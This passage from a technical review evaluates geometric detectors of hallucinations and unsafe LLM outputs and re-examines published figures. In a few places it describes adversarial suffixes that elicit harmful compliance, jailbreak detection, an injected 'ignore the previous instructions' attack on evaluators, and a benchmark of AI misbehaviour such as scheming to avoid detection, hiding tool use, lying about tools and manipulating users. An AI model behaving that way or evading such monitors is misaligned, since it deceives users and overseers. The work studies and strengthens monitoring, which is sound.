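All of these features first reduce each text to one vector. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the whole set of the prompt's token vectors with the whole set of the response's. It uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

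$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(p_i,p_j)} + \overline{k(r_i,r_j)} - 2\,\overline{k(p_i,r_j)}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of tokens, and the first two averages leave out a token's similarity to itself. The result is large if tokens resemble others from their own text more than they resemble tokens from the other text.

MMD detects differences in spread and shape that averaging removes. Suppose the prompt's two tokens lie at 0 and 4 on a line, and the response's two tokens both lie at 2. Both means are 2, so the distance between the mean-pooled vectors is zero. But the squared MMD with the kernel $e^{-|x-y|/2}$ is about 0.14 + 1 − 0.74 = 0.40.

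In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) applied MMD to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents placed in its prompt. They expected hallucinated answers to lie further from the prompt than answers the documents support. They took their vectors from attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step.

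For each head, the method computes the MMD, then estimates how likely a value that large would be by chance. To do this, it randomly reweights the tokens 2,048 times while preserving the similarity between neighbouring tokens. The head's score is one minus the resulting p-value, which makes short and long texts more comparable. The final score is the average over up to six heads, chosen because they scored hallucinations higher than supported answers on labelled examples.

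The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations:

| Test set | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short questions on a passage) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| MS MARCO (questions on web passages) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

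Nearly all the high scores are from SQuAD. The MS MARCO and news sets have longer texts and human labels, which makes them closer to real use. On these two sets, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its own words did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 on MS MARCO and 0.53 to 0.60 on news.

Using whole layers instead of selected heads reduced the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.78 to 0.55 for Llama 2 7B, and from 0.93 to 0.83 for Mistral. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and the procedure searches for those in which hallucinations lie further from the prompt. The results on new examples show that such heads exist, but not that hallucinated answers move away from the prompt in the model's representations as a whole.

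Oblovatny and colleagues also tried choosing heads without labelled hallucinations. They used datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With heads chosen on one such dataset, SNLI, the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.86 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama 2 7B and 0.94 for Llama 2 13B. With heads chosen on MNLI, a similar dataset, it fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 for all three models. An AUROC below 0.5 means that hallucinated answers tended to be closer to the prompt than supported ones, so the direction of the effect depended on which heads were chosen.

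### Removing the question from the answer

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) introduces question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD), which uses the orthogonal residual to detect hallucinated answers to factual questions. At each layer, the method takes the hidden states at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, and removes the part of the answer's state that lies along the question's, leaving the residual. QAOD then selects the layers and coordinates that best separate correct from hallucinated answers in the training data, favouring layers that differ from one another. A small neural network classifies the answer from the selected features. One version uses only the residual, and another adds the question's hidden state.

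When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the version with the question ranked first on all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. On the trivia dataset it scored 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the answer's hidden states alone.

To test transfer, Yao and colleagues trained on three general-knowledge datasets and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions:

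| Model | SAPLMA | Residual only | Residual and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Adding the question helped on familiar datasets but hurt on the new one. This is what one would expect if the classifier had learned which of the training questions the model tended to get wrong. A second experiment, again with BioASQ as the test, supports this reading:

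| Input to the classifier | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Answer only | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Question and answer, placed end to end | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Answer with a random direction removed | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Answer with the question's direction removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A classifier that received only the question, which contains no hallucination, reached 0.71 and 0.73. Much of the performance therefore comes from recognising difficult questions, just as a safety classifier can score well by recognising harmful prompts. Adding the residual raises these scores by roughly 0.05. For the larger model, the residual outperforms giving the classifier both vectors by only about 0.01, and these results come from a single training run.

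There is better evidence that the projection removes some information about topic. Yao and colleagues compared the representations with labels for the source dataset (biomedical or general) using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. Removing the question's direction lowered this alignment from 0.20 to 0.11 on Qwen3 14B and from 0.24 to 0.14 on Qwen3 30B. Alignment with the hallucination labels stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the projection removes only one of several thousand directions, and about half of the alignment with the source dataset remained.

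A safety classifier might benefit from the same step, since harm and topic are often mixed in its training data. But the part of a response that lies along the prompt could also be evidence of harm, because harmful compliance means carrying out the request in the prompt. Yao and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results do not show which effect would be larger.

### Whether harmful responses stray from the request

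The MMD detector relies on bad answers differing from their source, which is only partly true of hallucinations. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combined the cosine between a response and its source documents with two other measures of agreement, and set the threshold to catch 95% of hallucinations. When Sinha created false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the detector raised no false alarms. But when the errors were realistic ones made by ChatGPT, it flagged every faithful answer. The average dissimilarity was 0.49 for swapped answers and 0.11 for faithful ones, but in the ChatGPT test it was 0.33 for hallucinations and 0.30 for faithful answers.

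The errors were detectable, since GPT-4o-mini, when asked to judge the same kind of answers, caught 67% of the hallucinations and flagged 7% of the faithful answers. At a similar recall, Sinha's detector flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Distance seems to detect errors that change the subject but miss false sentences about the right subject, which stay close to their source.

Harmful responses may even reverse the expected direction. The table gives the distances one might expect for several responses to the request "How do I break into my neighbour's house?"

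| Response | Likely distance from the request | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | Very small | No |
| Gives instructions for breaking in | Small | Yes |
| Explains how to protect a house from burglars | Small | No |
| "I can't help with that." | Large | No |
| Gives a recipe for soup | Very large | No |

If these guesses are right, a detector that flags responses far from the prompt would flag the refusal and miss the instructions. Flagging close responses instead would catch the instructions but also flag the advice on preventing burglary. Either way, the distance would mostly measure whether the response engages with the request. Replies that repeat the request are a realistic test case, and *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) includes them in its benchmark for harmfulness measures.

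Some policy violations do stray from the request. In one example from Akrout and colleagues, whose method is described below, a customer asks a chatbot to check the status of a missing parcel, and the chatbot approves a $250 refund. A rule that flags only large distances between prompt and response, or only small ones, would not suit both this case and the burglary instructions.

These expectations remain almost untested. No published safety classifier appears to use the distance or angle between a prompt and its response as a feature. *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) is the closest match by title, but it uses "misalignment" to mean that an answer does not fit the question, not that it is harmful. Two studies from 2026 use prompt and response representations together to detect unsafe content, but neither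 measures a distance between them.

### Predicting how token vectors move

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, classify a text by how its vectors change from one token to the next. They assume that these changes follow different patterns in safe and unsafe text. The method works as follows:

1. An embedding model produces a vector for each token, which the method reduces to its 500 leading components, $y_k$.
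2. The method extends $y_k$ with products and powers of some of those components, up to the fourth order. The longer vector $z_k$ lets a linear formula approximate a nonlinear pattern.
3. Least squares finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts each vector from the one before, so that $z_{k+1} \approx A z_k$. This is called dynamic mode decomposition. There are four matrices, one each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses.
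4. For a new prompt and response, each matrix predicts the next token's vector at every step, and the method records the squared errors.

Let $E_u^{(r)}$ be the total squared error of the unsafe-response matrix on the response, $E_s^{(p)}$ that of the safe-prompt matrix on the prompt, and so on. The score is

$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \sqrt{E_u^{(r)} + E_u^{(p)}} - \sqrt{E_s^{(r)} + E_s^{(p)}}$$

The classifier flags the response as unsafe if $\Delta\mathcal{E}$ is below a threshold. A negative score means that the unsafe matrices predicted the text better. The explanation beside the paper's formula mistakenly links negative scores to safe outputs. The formula and decision rule are consistent with each other and with the earlier version for hallucinations in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026).

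Modeling movement can capture information in the order of tokens that averages and distances discard. For example, two sequences could each have equal numbers of +1 and −1, but one alternates between them while the other repeats each value in long runs. They have the same mean and variance, but the rule "the next value is the opposite of this one" predicts only the first. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, prove that for two stable linear systems with Gaussian noise, the classifier's error rate can fall exponentially with the length of the text. The proof does not depend on why the systems differ. If the safe and unsafe training texts cover different topics, the matrices may differ for that reason alone.

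Akrout and colleagues argue that including the prompt lets the classifier capture interactions between prompt and response. However, the score has no term that joins the two. It adds up errors within the prompt and errors within the response, and even leaves out the step from the last prompt token to the first response token. With a threshold of zero, the rule flags a response exactly when

$$\left(E_u^{(r)} - E_s^{(r)}\right) + \left(E_u^{(p)} - E_s^{(p)}\right) < 0$$

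This is a response score plus a prompt score, so it has the same limitation as the linear probe in the bleach example. At other thresholds, the square roots make the prompt's effect depend somewhat on the size of the response's errors, but not on what the response means in relation to the prompt. The response's vectors could contain information about the prompt if the embedding model processed both texts together, but the paper does not describe this.

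Adding the prompt could even make the refund example harder to detect. Suppose the squared errors on the response are 9 for the unsafe matrix and 16 for the safe one. The response alone scores 3 − 4 = −1, which is on the unsafe side of zero. If the innocent question about the parcel has errors of 16 and 9, both totals are 25 and the combined score is 5 − 5 = 0, which is no longer on the unsafe side. A harmful prompt also makes a refusal look less safe. Because the errors are summed over tokens, a long prompt can outweigh a short response.

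The experiments used three datasets of labelled prompts and responses and three embedding models. The table shows the F1, in percent, first without the prompt and then with it:

| Embedding model | Aegis | Synthetic CoT Safety | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 72.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 83.2 | 80.0 → 80.0 |
| Mistral | 67.5 → 67.5 | 79.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 78.2 |
| Llama 3 | 72.1 → 73.8 | 83.0 → 83.7 | 77.7 → 78.7 |

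The average gain was 0.7 points, and three of the nine cases showed no gain. The gain was larger for Aegis responses of at least 150 tokens, where F1 rose from 72.8 to 77.0 with Llama 3 and from 72.4 to 76.5 with Qwen3 Embedding. A guard model trained on Aegis reached 86.8 on the Aegis test set.

Akrout and colleagues attribute Llama 3's gain on Aegis to its causal attention. This is doubtful, because Qwen3 Embedding is also a decoder and gained nearly as much on the long responses. In their earlier work on hallucinations, Wilson and Akrout modified Llama 3 so that tokens could attend to later ones. If the safety experiments used the same version, its attention was not causal.

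The results on Synthetic CoT Safety are hard to interpret. Akrout and colleagues describe its responses as reasoning about safety followed by a clear refusal, so it is unclear what makes some of them unsafe. Few of the 710 test examples have at least 150 tokens, and on those, adding the prompt changed F1 by anywhere from −9.6 to +20 points.

On BeaverTails, Akrout and colleagues also tested classifiers given only the prompt. Their F1 scores were 73.1 with Qwen3 Embedding, 68.5 with Mistral and 66.6 with Llama 3. The reported recall and accuracy imply that about 55% of the examples were unsafe, so flagging every example would give an F1 of about 71. The Mistral and Llama 3 classifiers scored below that, although their accuracy was well above chance.

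The same calculation helps explain why the scores rise with length. On examples of at least 150 tokens, Qwen3 Embedding scored 83.4 with the prompt alone and 86.7 with the prompt and response together. But about 67% of these examples were unsafe, so flagging them all would score about 81. The combined classifier's accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 81.4%, much less than the rapid improvement the theory allows.

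These datasets also do little to test whether a classifier relates the prompt to the response, because the prompt or the response alone is often enough to predict the label. Labels can depend much more on the response than on the prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), for example, the best text classifier had an AUPRC of 0.052 with the prompt alone and 0.885 with both texts.

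### Prompt-side and response-side scores in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models allow a different comparison. They begin with the prompt followed by a fixed number of blank positions, which they fill in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Every blank position has a hidden state before the model has chosen any words. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) used these states to detect jailbreaks in three such models.

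Their detector, ReFuse, uses two linear probes. One reads the average final-layer hidden state of the prompt, and the other reads the average over the blank response positions, which can draw on the prompt through attention. Hazimeh and colleagues trained both to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using a dataset of 2,048 examples. Each probe outputs a score between 0 and 1, and ReFuse takes a weighted average:

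$$s = \lambda\, s_{\text{prompt}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{response}}$$

The method therefore combines two scores rather than measuring the distance between the two representations. The scores were usually similar for plainly worded harmful requests but often differed for jailbreaks, and which score was higher depended on the attack.

Without a detector, an average of 63.3% of attacks on the model LLaDA 8B produced harmful compliance across nine test sets. The prompt-side probe reduced this to 11.3%, the response-side probe to 11.6%, and their combination, ReFuse, to 3.3%. However, ReFuse also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12.2% to 15.6%. Combining the probes helped less on Dream 7B, where 13.2% of attacks succeeded with ReFuse and 20.3% with the prompt-side probe.

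To find out what the response-side probe had learned, Hazimeh and colleagues grouped its scores by the type of request and what the model eventually did:

| Request and outcome | Number | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 698 | 0.0000 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, refused | 22 | 0.0079 | 0.26 |
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Harmful, complied with | 1,575 | 0.9984 | 0.81 |

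Median scores were low for refusals of harmless requests and high for harmful compliance, the opposite of what a probe that mainly predicted refusal would produce. Refusal may still have some influence, since the top tenth of refused harmless requests scored above about 0.92, but with only 22 examples this is weak evidence.

The score does not measure whether the response is harmful either. Refusals of harmful requests are safe responses, but they scored slightly higher than harmful compliance. The design makes this likely, because the training labels describe requests and the blank positions contain no words yet. The response-side representation is computed entirely from the prompt, so it cannot distinguish between different responses the model might write to the same prompt.

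## Classification tests on labelled responses

The usual test of a geometric feature scores labelled responses and measures how well the scores agree with the labels. The labels may mark harmful compliance, violations of company policy, toxic language, or a kind of misbehaviour that the detector's developers did not anticipate.

### Refusals and harmful compliance

Xu compared refusals with harmful compliance in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. To obtain harmful compliance, Xu searched for a suffix for each of 800 harmful prompts. A suffix is a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to begin its response with a word such as "Sure". Even with the suffixes, the model refused 752 of the prompts and gave harmful help on 47.

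Xu used about 70% of these responses as the reference set, which contained 526 refusals and 33 cases of harmful compliance. Xu scored each remaining response by its average distance to the five nearest refusals minus its average distance to the five nearest harmful responses. At layer 9, where the classes were furthest apart in the training data, these scores gave the AUROC of 0.960 and AUPRC of 0.587 mentioned earlier.

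Xu also reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 of 0.481. Only one set of whole numbers fits both:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Refusal | 27 | 199 | 226 |

The detector caught all but one of the harmful responses, though 27 of its 40 flags were false alarms, a precision of about 33%. A detector that never flagged anything would have been more accurate, at 94%. Xu does not state how the threshold was chosen.

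The average distances look at first as if they contradict the high AUROC. Harmful responses lay 2.976 from the nearest harmful examples and 2.911 from the nearest refusals, so they were slightly closer to the wrong class. But AUROC depends only on how the scores of the two classes compare. Refusals lay just 1.326 from the nearest refusals. If they lay about 3 from the nearest harmful examples, an assumed figure, the typical scores would be:

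| Response | Distance to refusals | Distance to harmful examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 2.91 | 2.98 | −0.07 |
| Refusal | 1.33 | 3.00 (assumed) | −1.67 |

Both scores are negative, but the harmful response ranks well above the refusal. A threshold of zero has no special meaning here, partly because the reference set has 16 times as many refusals as harmful responses, and a larger set tends to contain closer neighbours.

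The distances also suggest that the detector has learned to recognise refusals. Refusals resemble one another, while harmful responses are scattered, so a response far from the refusals is probably not a refusal, but it may still be harmless. Xu measured the separation between classes as the squared distance between their centroids divided by the spread within them. Refusals were more separated from harmless answers (0.568) than from harmful compliance (0.275).

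Xu labels a response as a refusal only if it contains refusal language, and much of that language would appear in the first eight tokens, which the detector uses. The result is good evidence that early hidden states indicate whether the model is refusing. However, searching the same eight tokens for stock refusal phrases might work as well as the detector, and Xu does not report that comparison.

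All the prompts in this test were harmful, so the detector could not succeed just by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the 47 prompts that worked may still differ from the rest, for instance by asking for something milder. The small number of cases also makes the results imprecise. The detector caught 13 of 14, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 66% to nearly 100%, and the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04.

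Xu also ran a small pilot of activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model writes. The vector was the difference between the centroids of the refusals and the harmful responses. Xu tried it on the 14 prompts from the test set that had produced harmful compliance:

| Strength | Still harmful | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
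| 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

At a strength of 1.5, all 50 responses to harmless prompts kept their "benign" label. That label requires only that a response is neither unsafe nor a refusal, so a confused answer would also pass. The pilot shows that the direction between the two classes affects what the model does, which a classification test alone could not establish. But the main effect was refusals, so the direction may not represent harm. Xu picked the best strength on the same 14 prompts and did not try a random vector of equal length for comparison.

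### Violations of company policies

Rachmil and colleagues tested their whitening detector on DynaBench, a benchmark by Hoover and colleagues that pairs conversations with the policies they should follow. In one example, the policy allows discounts of up to 15%, and the assistant denies a customer a discount of about that size. The refusal violates the policy, so a detector that only recognised refusals would not be enough.

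GPT-4o wrote 100 short examples for each of the benchmark's 12 policy categories. The reference set consisted of the in-policy responses among 80 of each category's examples. The other 20, which included violations, were used to choose the layer and the threshold. A new conversation is assigned to the category whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it.

In the DynaBench tests, the hidden states came from a model that had not written the conversations. The results therefore concern how a model represents a violation it reads, rather than one it is about to commit.

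| Detector | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Whitening, Qwen2.5 7B | 86.0 |
| Whitening, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening, Gemma 2 9B | 75.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B, a guard model trained for this task | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge | 70.1 |
| Whitening, Mistral 7B | 66.8 |
| Linear probe for all categories, Qwen3 8B | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, asked to judge | 60.7 |
| Linear probe for each category, Qwen3 8B | 44.7 |
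| Llama Guard 3 | 20.9 |

The error rates that Rachmil and colleagues report for each category imply that about 45% of the test conversations break their policy. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of about 62, and the Mistral version and the better linear probe score only slightly higher.

The comparison with judges depends heavily on the choice of judge. Rachmil and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.1, to check the quality of their generated examples, after finding that it agreed with 96% of DynaBench's labels. The best whitening detector has an accuracy of about 88%, going by its category error rates, so its advantage over a strong judge is speed. It adds 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation when it can reuse hidden states that the model has already computed, compared with 1.47 seconds for GPT-4o-mini.

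The linear probes' poor performance is surprising because logistic regression nearly matched Mahalanobis distance in the prompt tests of Chrabąszcz and colleagues. Rachmil and colleagues suggest that there were too few labelled violations to train a probe. A badly placed threshold could also explain the result, since the examples were mostly single exchanges and the test conversations were longer. AUROC could show whether the ranking or the threshold was poor, which F1 cannot.

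Performance varied widely between categories:

| Category | Share of test set | Acceptable conversations flagged | Violations missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 19.7% | 15% | 12% | 0.85 |
| Content controls | 19.4% | 16% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Regulations | 15.7% | 14% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Tool use | 15.3% | 16% | 8% | 0.85 |
| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | 8.5% | 41% | 3% | 0.89 |
| Information leakage | 2.5% | 0% | 2% | 0.99 |
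| Transactions | 0.5% | 83% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Non-player characters (in games) | 0.5% | 75% | 67% | 0.36 |

The detector flagged 41% of the acceptable HIPAA conversations, but HIPAA still has a higher F1 than user experience because about two-thirds of its conversations are violations. Flagging every HIPAA conversation would already give an F1 of about 0.80. In the non-player characters category, which is tiny, the detector flagged acceptable conversations more often than violations.

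Even the false-positive rates of the largest categories would be a problem in practice. If 1% of real conversations broke a policy, a detector with 92% recall and a 15% false-positive rate would have about 6% precision.

Using a separate reference set for each category raised the AUROC to 0.84, from 0.67 with a single set for all policies. This is probably because a mixed reference set varies so much in topic that a violation no longer stands out. The distance would then reflect both topic and violation, whereas separate sets would hold topic roughly constant.

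Rachmil and colleagues also compared whitening with other scores. The table gives the F1, in percent:

| Score | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.2 | 65.8 |
| Energy score, based on a network's output values | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.5 | 66.2 |
| Whitening, 15 components | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The improvement over Mahalanobis distance must come largely from keeping only 15 components, since whitening all of them would give the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. With so few examples, the variance estimates for the other components are probably too inaccurate to help.

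The F1 for Qwen2.5 7B is 82.2 in this comparison and 86.0 in the main results, although Rachmil and colleagues describe the evaluation protocol as the same. They seem to use both numbers in their introduction, where they claim a lead of up to 9.1 points over fine-tuned detectors, which matches 82.2 minus 73.1, and up to 16 points over judges, which matches 86.0 minus 70.1. The category error rates fit the higher figure. Some numbers may come from an earlier run, but the paper gives no explanation. Whitening with Qwen2.5 ranks first with either figure. Smaller gaps deserve less weight, because changing the number of components between 10 and 50 moved the F1 for Llama between 72.4 and 76.7.

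Some evidence suggests that a guard model's hidden states contain information about violations that its verdict does not use. When Rachmil and colleagues applied whitening to the hidden states of DynaGuard 8B, F1 rose from 73.1 to 80.6. For the smallest DynaGuard, with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 65.2 to 77.6. However, the whitening version also had a threshold tuned for each category, which could account for part of the improvement.

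The detector's F1 also fell less than GPT-4o-mini's when Rachmil and colleagues inserted instructions meant to confuse the evaluator, such as an order to ignore the previous instructions and look for spam. F1 fell from 75.6 to 72.4 for whitening on Llama 3.1 8B, while it fell from 70.1 to 53.9 for GPT-4o-mini. The attack targeted systems that answer in words, so this does not show how well whitening would withstand an attack designed to change the distance.

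A harder test used records of AI agents (models that act through software tools) handling airline bookings. Rachmil and colleagues found 25 records in which the agent broke the airline's policy and paired them with 25 in which it did not. The AUROC was 0.87, similar to the DynaBench result. But with the threshold from the generated examples, F1 was only 0.67, which is what flagging all 50 records would give. The records contain tool calls and other material that the reference examples lack, so perhaps nearly all of them lay beyond the threshold.

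The ranking carried over to a new kind of data, but the threshold needed resetting. Doing this with 14 labelled records raised F1 to 0.86. That is a small number of labels, but it is more than a quarter of the test set, and the best threshold for these 50 records may not suit another 50.

### Distance from ordinary text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a one-class detector that uses embedding models instead of hidden states from the monitored model. Its reference set comes from a pool of about 40,000 harmless examples in three public instruction collections. Three embedding models each turn a text into a unit vector, and T3 computes four features from each vector's nearest neighbours.

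Two of the features use a sphere around each reference text, just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours in the reference set. They record whether a new text falls inside any of these spheres, and how many contain it. The other two use a sphere around the new text, whose size depends on its neighbours among the other texts being tested. They record whether any reference texts fall inside this sphere, and what share of them do. A density model fitted to safe texts combines the 12 numbers into one score.

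Nearly all of the accuracy tests use prompts or standalone texts such as social media posts. The table shows some of the results for one version of T3, including the share of safe texts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones:

| Test set | Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social media posts | 0.994 | 2% |
| HatEval | Hateful tweets | 0.990 | 4% |
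| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.958 | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.862 | 45% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 0.759 | 68% |
| XSTest | Harmful requests written to resemble harmless ones | 0.580 | 88% |

The safe texts in these tests come from the same collections as the reference set, while the harmful texts come from other sources. Tweets differ in style from instructions whether or not they are hateful, so T3 could score well on the first two sets without detecting hate. When the harmful texts are also instructions, performance is usually lower, and on XSTest it is close to chance.

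The same problem affects the results for other languages. T3 had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic texts in 14 languages, with only English text as its reference. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has a geometric signature that does not depend on language. But if the safe texts in the test are English, as the protocol implies, a detector that flagged all non-English text would also score highly on the other 13 languages. On the WildGuard data, Ganguly and colleagues count every adversarial prompt as harmful, even if the dataset labels it harmless. This favours T3 because one-class detectors flag unusual prompts.

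Two of T3's four features also depend on which other texts are in the test. In a separate experiment without those two features, T3 flagged 22.5% of safe texts on OffensEval, up from 0.1%. T3 may therefore detect a large group of similar harmful texts more easily than a single harmful message among ordinary traffic.

Ganguly and colleagues report only one accuracy test on model outputs. It uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the better of two responses to the same prompt. They treated the chosen responses as the safe reference set and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and all the other methods had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

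Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because many of the chosen responses contain toxic language and the two responses in a pair are often almost identical. The cosine between their vectors was above 0.95. The labels are also a poor measure of harm, since people may reject a harmless response for being less useful. The test is therefore weak evidence that T3 fails on harmful outputs, but no test on outputs has shown that it works. Ganguly and colleagues also ran T3 while a model was writing and found that it slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but they did not measure whether it stopped the right responses in that experiment.

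### Failures that the training data did not cover

Derya and Sunar (2026) write in *Revisiting JBShield* that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark that tests whether anomaly detectors can find misaligned behaviour across seven kinds of failure. The four researchers behind MAAD later released a benchmark called MOOD, described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). MOOD also covers seven kinds of failure and is probably a later version of MAAD. It has no result for Mahalanobis distance alone, so it cannot confirm the ranking, but it measures the effect of adding the distance to a guard model.

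Existing guard models have already seen examples of most known harms, which makes it hard to test them on new ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that deliberately exclude the seven failures. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer hidden states on safe conversations, taking the last token of each. The combined score is

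$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d_M(x)$$

where $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance. They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so the unfamiliar failures played no part in the choice. The threshold flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table gives the recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Failure | Unusual part | Guard model | Guard model and distance |
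|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Prompt | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | Prompt | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | Prompt | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | Response | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | Response | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | Response | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average of the seven | | 31.3% | 38.1% |

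Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, because they include a set of familiar harms. By this average, adding the distance improved all six guard models they trained, by 2.6 to 7.6 points. In five of the six, it helped more than adding perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

The three failures in which only the response is unusual are the most relevant to detecting unsafe outputs. Average recall on them rose from 56.6% to 63.1%. Their prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so unfamiliar prompts are unlikely to explain the improvement. This makes the result better evidence than T3's that distance can reflect something about the response. That something could still be style, since the flattering responses are full of effusive praise and the scheming ones include reasoning about being tested.

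The improvement also depended largely on the guard model's training on safe and unsafe examples. The distance raised Feng and colleagues' reported average by 6.0 points with the guard model's hidden states, but by only 0.6 points with those of the original Gemma model.

To measure false alarms on unusual text, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced this to 7.6% without lowering recall on the failures. Developers can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with only a few examples once they have noticed it, but they would have to do so for each kind of harmless text missing from the reference set. The result also supports the suspicion that T3's success in other languages could come from detecting the language.

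Anomaly detectors have given uneven results elsewhere too. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many of them on "quirky" models, which had been trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

A high AUROC on labelled responses is evidence that a feature will rank similar data well, but in nearly all of these tests the safe and unsafe responses follow different prompts. If 90% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones followed harmful prompts, a score that detected only whether the prompt was harmful would have an AUROC of 0.90.

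## Tests that hold the prompt fixed

Two numbers determine how well a classifier can do by recognising harmful prompts. Let $a$ be the share of unsafe responses that follow harmful prompts, and $b$ the share of safe responses that do. A score that depends only on whether the prompt is harmful has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

With the earlier shares of 90% and 10%, this gives an AUROC of 0.90. The score appears to detect unsafe responses although it contains no information about them, a problem called the prompt confound. If every prompt has as many safe responses as unsafe ones, $a$ equals $b$ and the AUROC drops to 0.5, even if the score recognises harmful prompts perfectly. A prompt-matched test, which compares safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, therefore removes the confound. The whitening detector for company policies and Xu's nearest-neighbour test both lack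 some of the controls described here.

### Controls for the prompt

Keeping the training prompts out of the test set does not solve the problem. It prevents a classifier from memorising individual prompts, but new harmful prompts still resemble the old ones. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, measured the remaining effect with a prompt-only ablation, which withholds the response and tests how well the prompt predicts the response's label. The score compared each prompt's vector with two centroids, one for prompts that had received safe responses and one for prompts that had received unsafe ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over four embedding models:

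| Dataset | All prompts | Prompts with both safe and unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 |

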